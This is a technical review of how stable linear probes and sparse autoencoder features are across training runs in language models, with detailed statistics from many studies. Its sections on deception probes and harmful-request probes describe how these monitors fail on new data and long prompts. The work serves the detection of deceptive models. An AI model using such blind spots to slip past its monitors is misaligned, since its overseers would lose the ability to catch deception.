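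*J* = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + (α/2)‖*w*‖²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for examples of the concept and 0 for the others, and α sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The first part of the loss is convex, so its value halfway between two weight vectors is never higher than the average of their values. The squared penalty at the midpoint of two different vectors is always lower than the average. For example, the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have a squared length of 4, but their midpoint, (1, 1), has a squared length of 2. Only one weight vector can therefore have the lowest loss, because if two did, the point halfway between them would have an even lower loss.

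Mehrafarin and Konstas train until the slope of the loss is at most 0.000001 in every coordinate, so the starting weights should have almost no effect on the result.

A linear probe can still vary between seeds if it has no penalty or stops early. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models represent who is supposed to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". Its linear probes had no penalty and trained for a fixed 100 passes. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was as high as 6.4 percentage points, or about three of the 48 test items. Probes with hidden layers also aren't guaranteed to agree across seeds, because their objective isn't convex.

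### How a penalty breaks ties

Suppose two coordinates of the activations are identical in all the training data. The score then depends only on the sum of their weights. If the best sum is 2, these solutions all make the same predictions:

| First weight | Second weight | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The squared penalty is lowest for the even split, so every run ends there. Without a penalty, the split would depend on the seed. The coordinates are identical, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference between them stays constant. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (1.2, 0.8), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.7, 1.3).

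The weights are underdetermined, and the penalty hides this. The even split doesn't show which coordinate the language model uses. If a new input has values of 1 and −1 on the two coordinates, the solution (2, 0) gives a score of 2, (0, 2) gives −2 and the even split gives 0.

The tie-break also depends on units. If the second coordinate is multiplied by 10, a smaller weight on it has the same effect, so using it adds less to the penalty. The penalty is then lowest at weights of about 0.02 and 0.2, and 99% of the score comes from the second coordinate. All seeds would agree on this split as well. Mehrafarin and Konstas rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training, which prevents large coordinates from dominating, but this choice also affects the direction.

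### Sixty-four examples in 2,048 dimensions

Real activations rarely have identical coordinates, but they often have far more coordinates than there are training examples. For example, Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty, on OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. Each activation had 2,048 coordinates, while each probe learned from 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones.

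Sixty-four activations span at most 64 dimensions. In the other 1,984 or more, changing the probe's weights doesn't change its score on any training example, so many different directions separate the two classes perfectly. Weight in these unused dimensions increases the penalty without improving the fit, so a penalised probe ends up with none there. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* that when the classes are separable, a logistic probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes. This is the unique direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

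Reblitz-Richardson trained the probes for a fixed 50 passes, so the seed could still affect the results. An early analysis tracked how the directions developed during the language model's pretraining, without fixing the probes' seed. The average cosine similarity between the six directions jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28 from one saved version of the model to another. Fixing the seed removed the jumps and left the accuracy curve unchanged. The versions are then comparable, but the level of similarity may still depend on the seed, which repeating the analysis with several seeds would test.

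### Resampling the examples

A bootstrap tests how much a direction depends on the particular training examples. Reblitz-Richardson drew 32 pairs of sentences at random from the original 32, allowing repeats, so each new sample left out about a third of the pairs. They then trained a probe on the new sample and compared its direction with the original, counting a direction as stable if the cosine similarity was above 0.8. After 200 repetitions for each concept and layer, the average similarity was 0.74–0.80 in the first six layers and above 0.80 in the other ten, with one exception at 0.792.

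A null comparison makes these figures less impressive. Suppose the 32 pairs have nothing in common, and the difference between the two sentences in each pair points in its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The average difference is then proportional to the sum of 32 perpendicular vectors. If *n*ᵢ is the number of times pair *i* appears in the new sample, the cosine similarity between the old and new averages is:

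32 / (√32 × √(Σᵢ *n*ᵢ²)) ≈ 32 / (√32 × √63) ≈ 0.71

The similarity is high only because the two samples share most of their pairs. Repeated pairs don't affect a maximum-margin probe, so its similarity would be even higher, about 0.80. Real activations are not perpendicular, and these probes did not train all the way to the maximum margin, so neither figure is an exact baseline. But a cosine of 0.8 is weak evidence that 32 pairs determine a direction. Comparing probes trained on separate halves of the pairs would be a better test, because the baseline would be close to zero.

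The probes classified held-out sentences almost perfectly, though with only 16 per concept, so they did learn something that the sentences share. High accuracy shows that the classes are easy to separate, but the exact direction can still be uncertain.

Reblitz-Richardson also estimated directions from an independent set of short moral scenarios, using the larger OLMo-2 7B. For each concept, the directions from the two data sets had a cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.21. Two random directions in that model typically have a similarity of about 0.016, so the two data sets agreed somewhat. Reblitz-Richardson takes this as evidence that the directions reflect the model's representations rather than one data set.

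The low similarity could be noise, because there were only five scenarios per concept. But some of the agreement could come from contrasting moral text with neutral text in both data sets. This effect can be strong. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic, had an average similarity of 0.53 to one another when the probes contrasted them all with the same neutral sentences, but only 0.013 when each concept had its own matched sentences. A more informative test would be whether "care" in one data set is closer to "care" in the other than to "fairness".

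Resampling also can't reveal a misleading cue that is present throughout the data set, like the surgical ink in the skin-cancer photographs. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports median bootstrap similarities close to 1 for nearly all of its probes for chemical properties, but warns that this doesn't rule out such confounds in the directions.

### Probe weights and activation patterns

A probe's weights can vary between samples even when the difference between the classes is stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a language model's step-by-step solution into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether copying it produced the correct answer. They then trained 150 probes to predict the label, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

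Each probe was trained five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and the two least similar versions were compared. The median cosine similarity between their weights was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen. For the difference between class means, which is the average activation of one class minus that of the other, it was 0.99 in both models. This is far above the similarity of about 0.75 that the class-mean differences would have if different questions had nothing in common, since any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions.

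The probe weights also pointed in a very different direction from the activation pattern, which describes how activations change as the probe's score rises. The median similarity between the two was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The activation pattern was almost the same vector as the class-mean difference.

The weights differ from the pattern because a good classifier cancels noise. Suppose a signal *s* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and *n* is noise unrelated to the class:

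- The first coordinate is *s* + *n*.
- The second coordinate is *n*/3.

The second coordinate alone carries no information about the class, but subtracting three times its value from the first leaves exactly *s*. If *s* = 1 and *n* = 6, the activation is (7, 2) and the score is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The ideal weights are therefore proportional to (1, −3). The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so their difference points along (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Both are correct, because the weights are for detecting the class while the class-mean difference describes how the two classes' activations differ.

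When two classes have normal distributions with the same covariance Σ, the direction that best separates them is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means. Multiplying these weights by the covariance of the activations undoes the correction for noise and gives the pattern. In the example, this turns (1, −3) back into a multiple of (1, 0). The weights depend on the estimated noise as well as the estimated means, and both change with a new sample, which helps explain why the weights are less stable than the pattern.

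The distinction matters to researchers who steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three language models. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the class-mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

But a stable difference doesn't guarantee that steering will work. When Mehrafarin and Konstas steered Llama with a related direction averaged over each task, its accuracy stayed at 46%. Accuracy rose to 85% when they built a separate direction for each question, using knowledge of which activations had led to the right answer.

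### Agreement in accuracy, direction and verdicts

Two probes can have the same accuracy but different directions. As with the truth probes, different directions don't always lead to different classifications. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions around the origin, two probes with thresholds of zero and a cosine similarity of 0.82 would classify 19% of them differently. If the classes were well separated, the two probes might classify every input the same way.

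Verdicts can change even if the probe stays the same. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes to identify positive film reviews or spam messages from the activations of three language models. Khatri then ran the models with different batch sizes and number formats, which change how the computer rounds, and compared the verdicts of probes on the same examples:

| Position in the text | Average change in accuracy (points) | Verdicts changed (%) | Changed where the generated text matched (%) | Changed where it differed (%) |
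|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 5th generated token | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 3.75 |
| 20th generated token | 0.31 | 2.76 | 0.15 | 12.87 |

At the 20th token, nine times as many verdicts changed as you would expect from the accuracy figures. Most of the changes did not affect overall accuracy because 6,671 verdicts switched in one direction and 6,813 in the other, nearly cancelling out.

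Most of the changed verdicts came from changes in the generated text. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues with different text. In a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the 20th token in 25% of cases. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Retraining the probes with the same seed on the same activations reproduced every accuracy score exactly. Khatri did not try other seeds, so the study can't show whether retraining with a different seed would change more verdicts than rounding does.

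### Error bars and new kinds of input

Kramár and colleagues measured variation between seeds because many of the probes they tested for Gemini have hidden layers. They trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Using that seed instead of a typical one reduced the test loss by a median of only 0.003. Changing from a simple linear probe to the best design reduced it by 0.039, from 0.064 to 0.025.

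In the paper's chart, the error bars for probes show how much the test loss would vary across repeats of training 100 seeds and keeping the best. A fully trained convex probe would therefore have almost no error bar, even with a tiny test set. The error bars for language models used as classifiers, which were run only once, instead show the uncertainty due to the limited number of test examples.

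Neither kind of error bar covers a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues trained the three probes below on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts that could contain around a million tokens:

| How the probe combines its scores for individual tokens | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt (linear probe) | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
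| Highest single-token score for each of several learned directions, added together | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |

The linear probe misses nearly all the long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 0.01% of a million-token prompt, so it barely changes the average. Retraining with new seeds wouldn't help. The problem is the probe's design, since other designs caught most of the long attacks after training on short prompts.

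*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a similar contrast between familiar and new data for probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. When the seed changed, which also changed how the data were split, the standard deviation in AUROC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models. When the probes were tested on a different data set, it was about 0.20 for two of the models.

### Deception probes: the probe, the data or the concept

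The cause is harder to find when deception probes fail on new data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations which instruction it had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement to stop the probe from detecting whether the statement was true instead.

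The researchers trained 2,000 probes, varying the wording of the instruction, the set of facts, the layer and the way of selecting tokens. The wording explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. The probes were penalised logistic regressions, so retraining them with new seeds should have revealed almost none of this variation.

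With the standard wording, the average AUROC on ten deception test sets was 0.689. On one set, in which prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it can otherwise state correctly, it was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. An instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on that set to 0.697. Choosing the best wording for each test set gave an average of 0.797, but these choices relied on the test results, so some of the gain may be luck.

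The probe's linear form is probably not the main problem. Linear probes trained on examples from each test set separated the classes in nine of the ten sets, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples, though they may have relied on cues peculiar to each set.

The training data are a more likely cause. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) provides further evidence by comparing cases in which Llama 3.1 70B followed an instruction to deceive with cases in which it deceived spontaneously because the scenario gave it a reason to. The directions for the two settings partly overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 for random directions.

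Probes trained on spontaneous deception were 98.0% accurate on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception were at most 89.3% accurate on spontaneous deception. Probes that also had to identify the type of deception transferred much worse. After training on instructed examples, they recognised every instructed fabrication but only 16.4% of spontaneous ones, and they labelled 99.5% of honest answers correctly. Comparing seeds would have revealed little of this problem, because results for the three seeds stayed within about two points of these averages.

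Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe trained to detect it also works on more obvious cases. The noisier labels for spontaneous deception may also have made the probes rely less on features specific to that setting.

The concept of deception may also be unclear, but finding separate directions for separate kinds of deception doesn't prove it. Natarajan and colleagues' list includes white lies, bluffs and partial truths, which could all be clear cases of deception and still produce different activations. To show that the concept is unclear, researchers would need to find people who understand it and still disagree about whether the same responses are deceptive.

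Luikham checked the labels from a language model that judged which responses were deceptive. Its verdicts matched a person's on 85% of 120 responses for fabrication and 82% for omission. Sometimes the language model counted an answer as an omission because it left out details that the user didn't need. A clearer definition could settle those cases. Because only one person rated the responses, the check can't show whether people would still disagree after agreeing on a definition.

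## Sparse autoencoders: how many features reappear in a second run

Unlike a penalised linear probe, which reaches the same best solution from every seed, an SAE may reach different solutions, because it learns thousands of directions at once and its loss is not convex. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same activations from a small language model, changing only the random starting weights. Only 42% of the features in one SAE had a close match in the other. Other studies have reported much higher agreement, partly because they used different dictionary sizes, SAE types and measures of agreement.

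### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature activations *z*, and the decoder uses *z* to rebuild the original:

*z* = σ(*W*enc *h* + *b*enc)

*ĥ* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec

Each column of *W*dec is one feature's direction, usually scaled to length one. Here σ is a function that sets most entries of *z* to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus, in some versions, a penalty for using too many features:

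‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + α × (sparsity penalty)

If the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the activation as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the second option uses one feature instead of two. Real dictionaries offer far more choice. Paulo and Belrose's had 32,768 directions for activations with 768 dimensions.

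SAE types differ mainly in how they keep *z* sparse. The standard type uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty equal to the sum of the feature activations (7 for the two-feature solution above and 5 for the other). TopK keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. BatchTopK applies the same limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

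### Matching two dictionaries

Like the units of a neural network, features come in an arbitrary order, so researchers have to match them across runs before counting how many reappear. They usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. This is a fairly loose standard, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees between the directions.

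Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, even if several features end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The two methods can give different answers:

| | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Feature A2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Both A features have B1 as their nearest neighbour, with similarities above the 0.7 threshold, so nearest-neighbour matching counts both as shared. The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because this gives a higher total similarity (0.95 + 0.20) than the alternative (0.30 + 0.80). Only A1 then passes the threshold.

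In practice, the choice of matching method has made little difference at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used nearest neighbours in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and found that the set of matched features overlapped by 97.8% with the set from the Hungarian algorithm.

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter rule. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a similarly strict count alongside the average similarity and the share of features above 0.7, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other studies. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting how many matched pairs pass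 a test of their effects on the model's output, because features with similar directions can have different effects.

### How many matches are due to chance

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries to measure how often features match by chance. A rotation preserves all the angles within a dictionary, so any clusters of similar features remain, but it destroys the correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no pair of features reached a similarity of 0.7.

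We would expect this in a space with many dimensions. Lim and colleagues' dictionaries had 8,192 features in 512 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the highest among all 67 million possible pairs would be only about 0.25.

The rotation may make the baseline slightly too low. Language model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so two SAEs could become similar just by concentrating on the same few directions. A rotation removes that similarity too. Training SAEs on an untrained language model, as Gerasimov and colleagues also did, controls for this similarity better.

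Features are much more likely to match by chance in spaces with few dimensions. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features in 8 dimensions. A random direction there has about a 44% chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one or more of 16 others, if opposite directions also count as a match. Two unrelated dictionaries would have an average similarity of roughly 0.6 after one-to-one matching. The TopK SAE's average similarity to the true features was 0.97, but the standard SAE's was 0.63, barely better than chance.

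### From 30% to 93%

Paulo and Belrose trained their two SAEs on 8 billion tokens, using activations from the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. Most features either closely matched a feature in the other run or resembled none of them. In a much larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia activations. On average, about 35% of the features in each of the nine SAEs appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. The share found in only one run fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that reaches zero. They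 concluded that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They also trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, and reported an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. Their measure uses the best one-to-one pairing of the *n* features in each dictionary:

PW-MCC = (1/*n*) × Σ |cos(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)|

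Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the directions of the two features in pair *i*. An average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared. If half the features match at 0.98 and the other half at 0.50, the average is 0.74, but only half pass the 0.7 threshold. If every feature matches at 0.72, the average is slightly lower, but all pass.

Song and colleagues' data show a similar mixture. About 83% of their matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so at most that share could have passed 0.7. Another 2% were below 0.2, which is close to what chance would produce. Common features matched better than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.96 for features active on more than 26,700 of every million tokens, and 0.51 for the few active on fewer than 2.4 per million.

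Very small dictionaries can have even more of their features reappear. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 15 features to sort the sentences in a language model's reasoning into types. Across five seeds, pairs of runs shared an average of 93.3% of their features, or 14 out of 15.

| SAE | Number of features | Measure | Agreement between two runs |
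|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | Share at 0.7 or above | 93.3% |
| Song and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average similarity | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | Share at 0.7 or above, decoder only | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Share at 0.7 or above, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Share at 0.7 or above, encoder and decoder | 30% |

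The SAEs in this table differ in more than size, but Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell when they increased only the number of features.

### Why size matters

Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data suggest one reason why runs disagree. When they gave an SAE 160 features to represent 80 true ones, the learned features were very similar to the true ones (0.95 on average) but less similar between runs (0.77). With spare capacity, an SAE can represent the same true feature in several acceptable ways, and different runs learn different ones. When an SAE had only 80 features for 800 true ones, average similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between runs. An SAE can therefore have too many or too few features for runs to agree, and nobody knows the right number for a language model.

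Song and colleagues also cite a theorem on when a dictionary is identifiable. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* features, different sets of feature activations always produce different sums, and the data include enough combinations. Any two dictionaries that reconstruct the data perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs, for example, explained about 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their features are unique.

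A larger dictionary may have a lower percentage of features that reappear because it keeps most of the common features of smaller ones and adds many rarer features, which reappear less reliably. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match at 0.7 in each of five larger ones, up to 131,072, and more common features were more likely to persist. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the larger dictionary also had more shared features, about 39,000 (30% of 131,000) compared with about 14,000 (42% of 32,768), although the two SAEs came from different language models.

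### Ninety-six runs of the same autoencoder

With only two runs, a researcher can't tell whether an unmatched feature is one that nearly always reappears or one that never does. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's seventh layer, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each feature in one run, they estimated its reappearance probability:

*p̂*ᵢ = (number of other runs with a feature at a similarity of 0.7 or above) / 95

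A feature counted as stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more), and as unstable if it had a match in at most 5% (four or fewer). On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, which is also the average share of features that one run has in common with another. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues then compared types of SAE on the same layer:

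| SAE type | Features active at once | Variance explained (%) | Unstable features (%) | Stable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 0.3 | 81.0 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6 | 0.6 | 76.4 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 5.3 | 61.9 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.8 | 52.2 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 11.8 | 49.9 |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2 | 9.7 | 52.3 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6 | 2.8 | 71.6 |
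| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4 | 3.4 | 62.0 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 3.8 | 60.2 |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work with several different limits on the number of active features. Allowing more active features improved TopK's reconstruction but made its features less stable. Standard ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but explained less of the variance. Better reconstruction doesn't always require less stable features. JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80, with about a third as many unstable features.

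These results agree with Paulo and Belrose, who also found ReLU SAEs more consistent than TopK ones. They also agree with the earlier paper *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which found that standard SAEs learned similar features from different seeds. In the same paper, SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's final output learned very different features from different seeds, because many sets of features could produce the same output.

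But Song and colleagues ranked TopK SAEs as more stable than standard ones. Part of the reason may be that their average includes every feature, even those that are almost never active. The standard SAE had more of these, and they matched poorly. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement between runs, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared several fixed levels of sparsity. Which type looks more stable can therefore depend on how researchers treat rarely active features and choose settings.

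Inactive features can distort results for TopK SAEs too. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in each of two other runs. About 64% of features were stable with *k* = 64 and 56% with *k* = 128, but only 3.4% with *k* = 256. With *k* = 256, 69% of the features were never active. Only about 16% of the active features were stable, however, so inactive features explain only part of the drop.

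### More training and more data

Longer training reduces the disagreement between runs but does not eliminate it, which suggests that the disagreement is not only noise. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. It was already 9.8% in the standard setup with 1 billion tokens, so ten times as much training removed less than a fifth of the unstable features. The share of stable features kept rising, but more and more slowly.

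This suggests that only some of the disagreement is noise. The remaining 8% is consistent with underdetermination, but a flat curve can't show whether the different solutions are equally good. Some runs may instead be stuck in slightly worse local optima, like *k*-means runs with bad starting centres.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the amount of data. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching features rose steadily:

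| Training tokens | BatchTopK, features shared with the 500-million-token SAE (%) | ReLU, features shared with the 500-million-token SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

Reconstruction levelled off much sooner. It was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was generally very close to the 500-million result. A researcher who stopped training at that point could therefore have a dictionary in which most features would still change with more data.

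Each of these percentages compares a briefly trained SAE with a fully trained one, so they don't measure agreement between seeds. The SAEs may even have started from the same weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three examples of matched ReLU features, the feature had the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 and 1,507), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. If the starting weights were the same, SAEs with different ones would probably share fewer features.

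### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs is expensive, so Lim and colleagues tested whether one run contains enough information to predict which features will reappear. They calculated six statistics for each feature:

- how often it is active
- how strongly it is active on average
- how much the reconstruction suffers without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias, which affects how easily it activates
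- its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which they call neighbour crowding

A logistic regression on all six predictors separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for activation frequency alone. The lower score for frequency is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that common features match better on average, because their data also show wide variation among features of similar frequency.

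Neighbour crowding was the best single predictor of whether a feature would reappear, with an AUROC of 0.82. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought every run would find isolated directions and crowded regions would leave more room for runs to differ.

Lim and colleagues checked whether the result was an artefact of features in crowded regions matching neighbours of their true counterparts. They first compared when the features were active. A stable feature and its match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. They also repeated the prediction with a rotated partner dictionary, labelling the features with the highest accidental similarities as stable. Crowding then predicted the labels no better than chance.

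The figure of 0.87 probably overstates how well the method would work on a complete dictionary. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the other two runs, and these are likely to be the hardest to classify. Their labels are also rough, since a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each of the two runs has a 25% chance of being labelled stable and a 25% chance of being labelled unstable. But the results were slightly better when they compared each feature with four other runs, so the small number of runs doesn't seem to have produced the effect.

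A predictor fitted on one model can work on another. One fitted on Pythia-70M had an AUROC of 0.82 on Pythia-410M, nearly as high as one fitted on Pythia-410M itself (0.83). On GPT-2 it did worse than chance until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to suit that model, which raised its AUROC to 0.77. A predictor fitted on SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reached only 0.70 on SAEs trained on a billion. Researchers would therefore still need several runs of at least one comparable SAE to fit the predictor.

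### Shared data order and shared starting weights

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every run the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes features easier to match, so completely independent runs might agree less than the published figures suggest.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) compares SAEs with 16,384 features at a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. Two SAEs that started with identical weights but saw the data in different orders shared only 30.0% of their features after about 200 million activations, so data order alone was enough to change most features at this threshold. SAEs with different starting weights shared 19.8%, so shared starting weights still had some influence. Agreement fell during training for the runs that started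 out identical and rose for the runs that started out different. To measure how much a shared data order raises agreement, researchers would have to train SAEs with different starting weights twice, once with the same data order and once with different orders.

Shared starting weights can also make a method look more stable than it is. Archetypal SAEs aim to make features more consistent by keeping each direction within the range of the training data. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes their stability mainly to starting every run from the same *k*-means centres. For an image model, the difference between runs was 0.433 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting weights and 0.243 for archetypal SAEs. It fell to 0.068 when ordinary TopK SAEs started from the same *k*-means centres. For Pythia-160M, the three differences were 0.200, 0.170 and 0.112, in the same order.

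The same problem can affect comparisons between layers of a language model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect this partly explains another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

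## Sparse autoencoders: what the features that do not reappear are

About a tenth of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had matches in almost none of the other 95 runs. These unstable features could be noise, they could arise because several solutions fit equally well, or the model's concepts may not correspond to single directions. The evidence counts against pure noise but is weaker at distinguishing the other two explanations.

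### Different axes for the same space

Suppose part of a model's activation varies within a plane. One SAE run might describe it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The point (2, 1) has coordinates 2.2 and −0.4 on the second pair, and both pairs rebuild it exactly. If the points spread evenly around the plane, every rotated pair works equally well. Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, so they need extra directions to cover the plane, but different runs can rotate those too.

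With more dimensions, rotated axes may have no match at all. In four dimensions, these directions are at right angles to one another:

(1, 1, 1, 1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

Each new axis has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every original axis, so none passes the usual threshold of 0.7. A researcher who compared single features would find no matches between the two sets of axes, even though they describe the same space.

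Gerasimov and colleagues therefore compared whole subspaces. They took the directions of all the unstable features in one run, *a*, and found the *r* perpendicular directions that capture as much of them as possible. They then measured how much of another run's unstable features lies in the space that these *r* directions span:

EV(*a* → *s*) = ‖*P*ₐ*X*ₛ‖² / ‖*X*ₛ‖²

Here *X*ₛ contains the unstable directions of run *s*, and *P*ₐ projects them onto the space fitted to run *a*. The score is 1 if they all lie in that space, as in the four-dimensional example, and 0 if they are all perpendicular to it. On average, over all pairs of the 96 runs, a space fitted to one run captured the unstable features of another run nearly as well as the second run's own space did.

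The unstable features also used fewer dimensions than the same number of stable features. Their effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those the features barely use, was 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (about 450–500), compared with about 80% (620) for the stable features.

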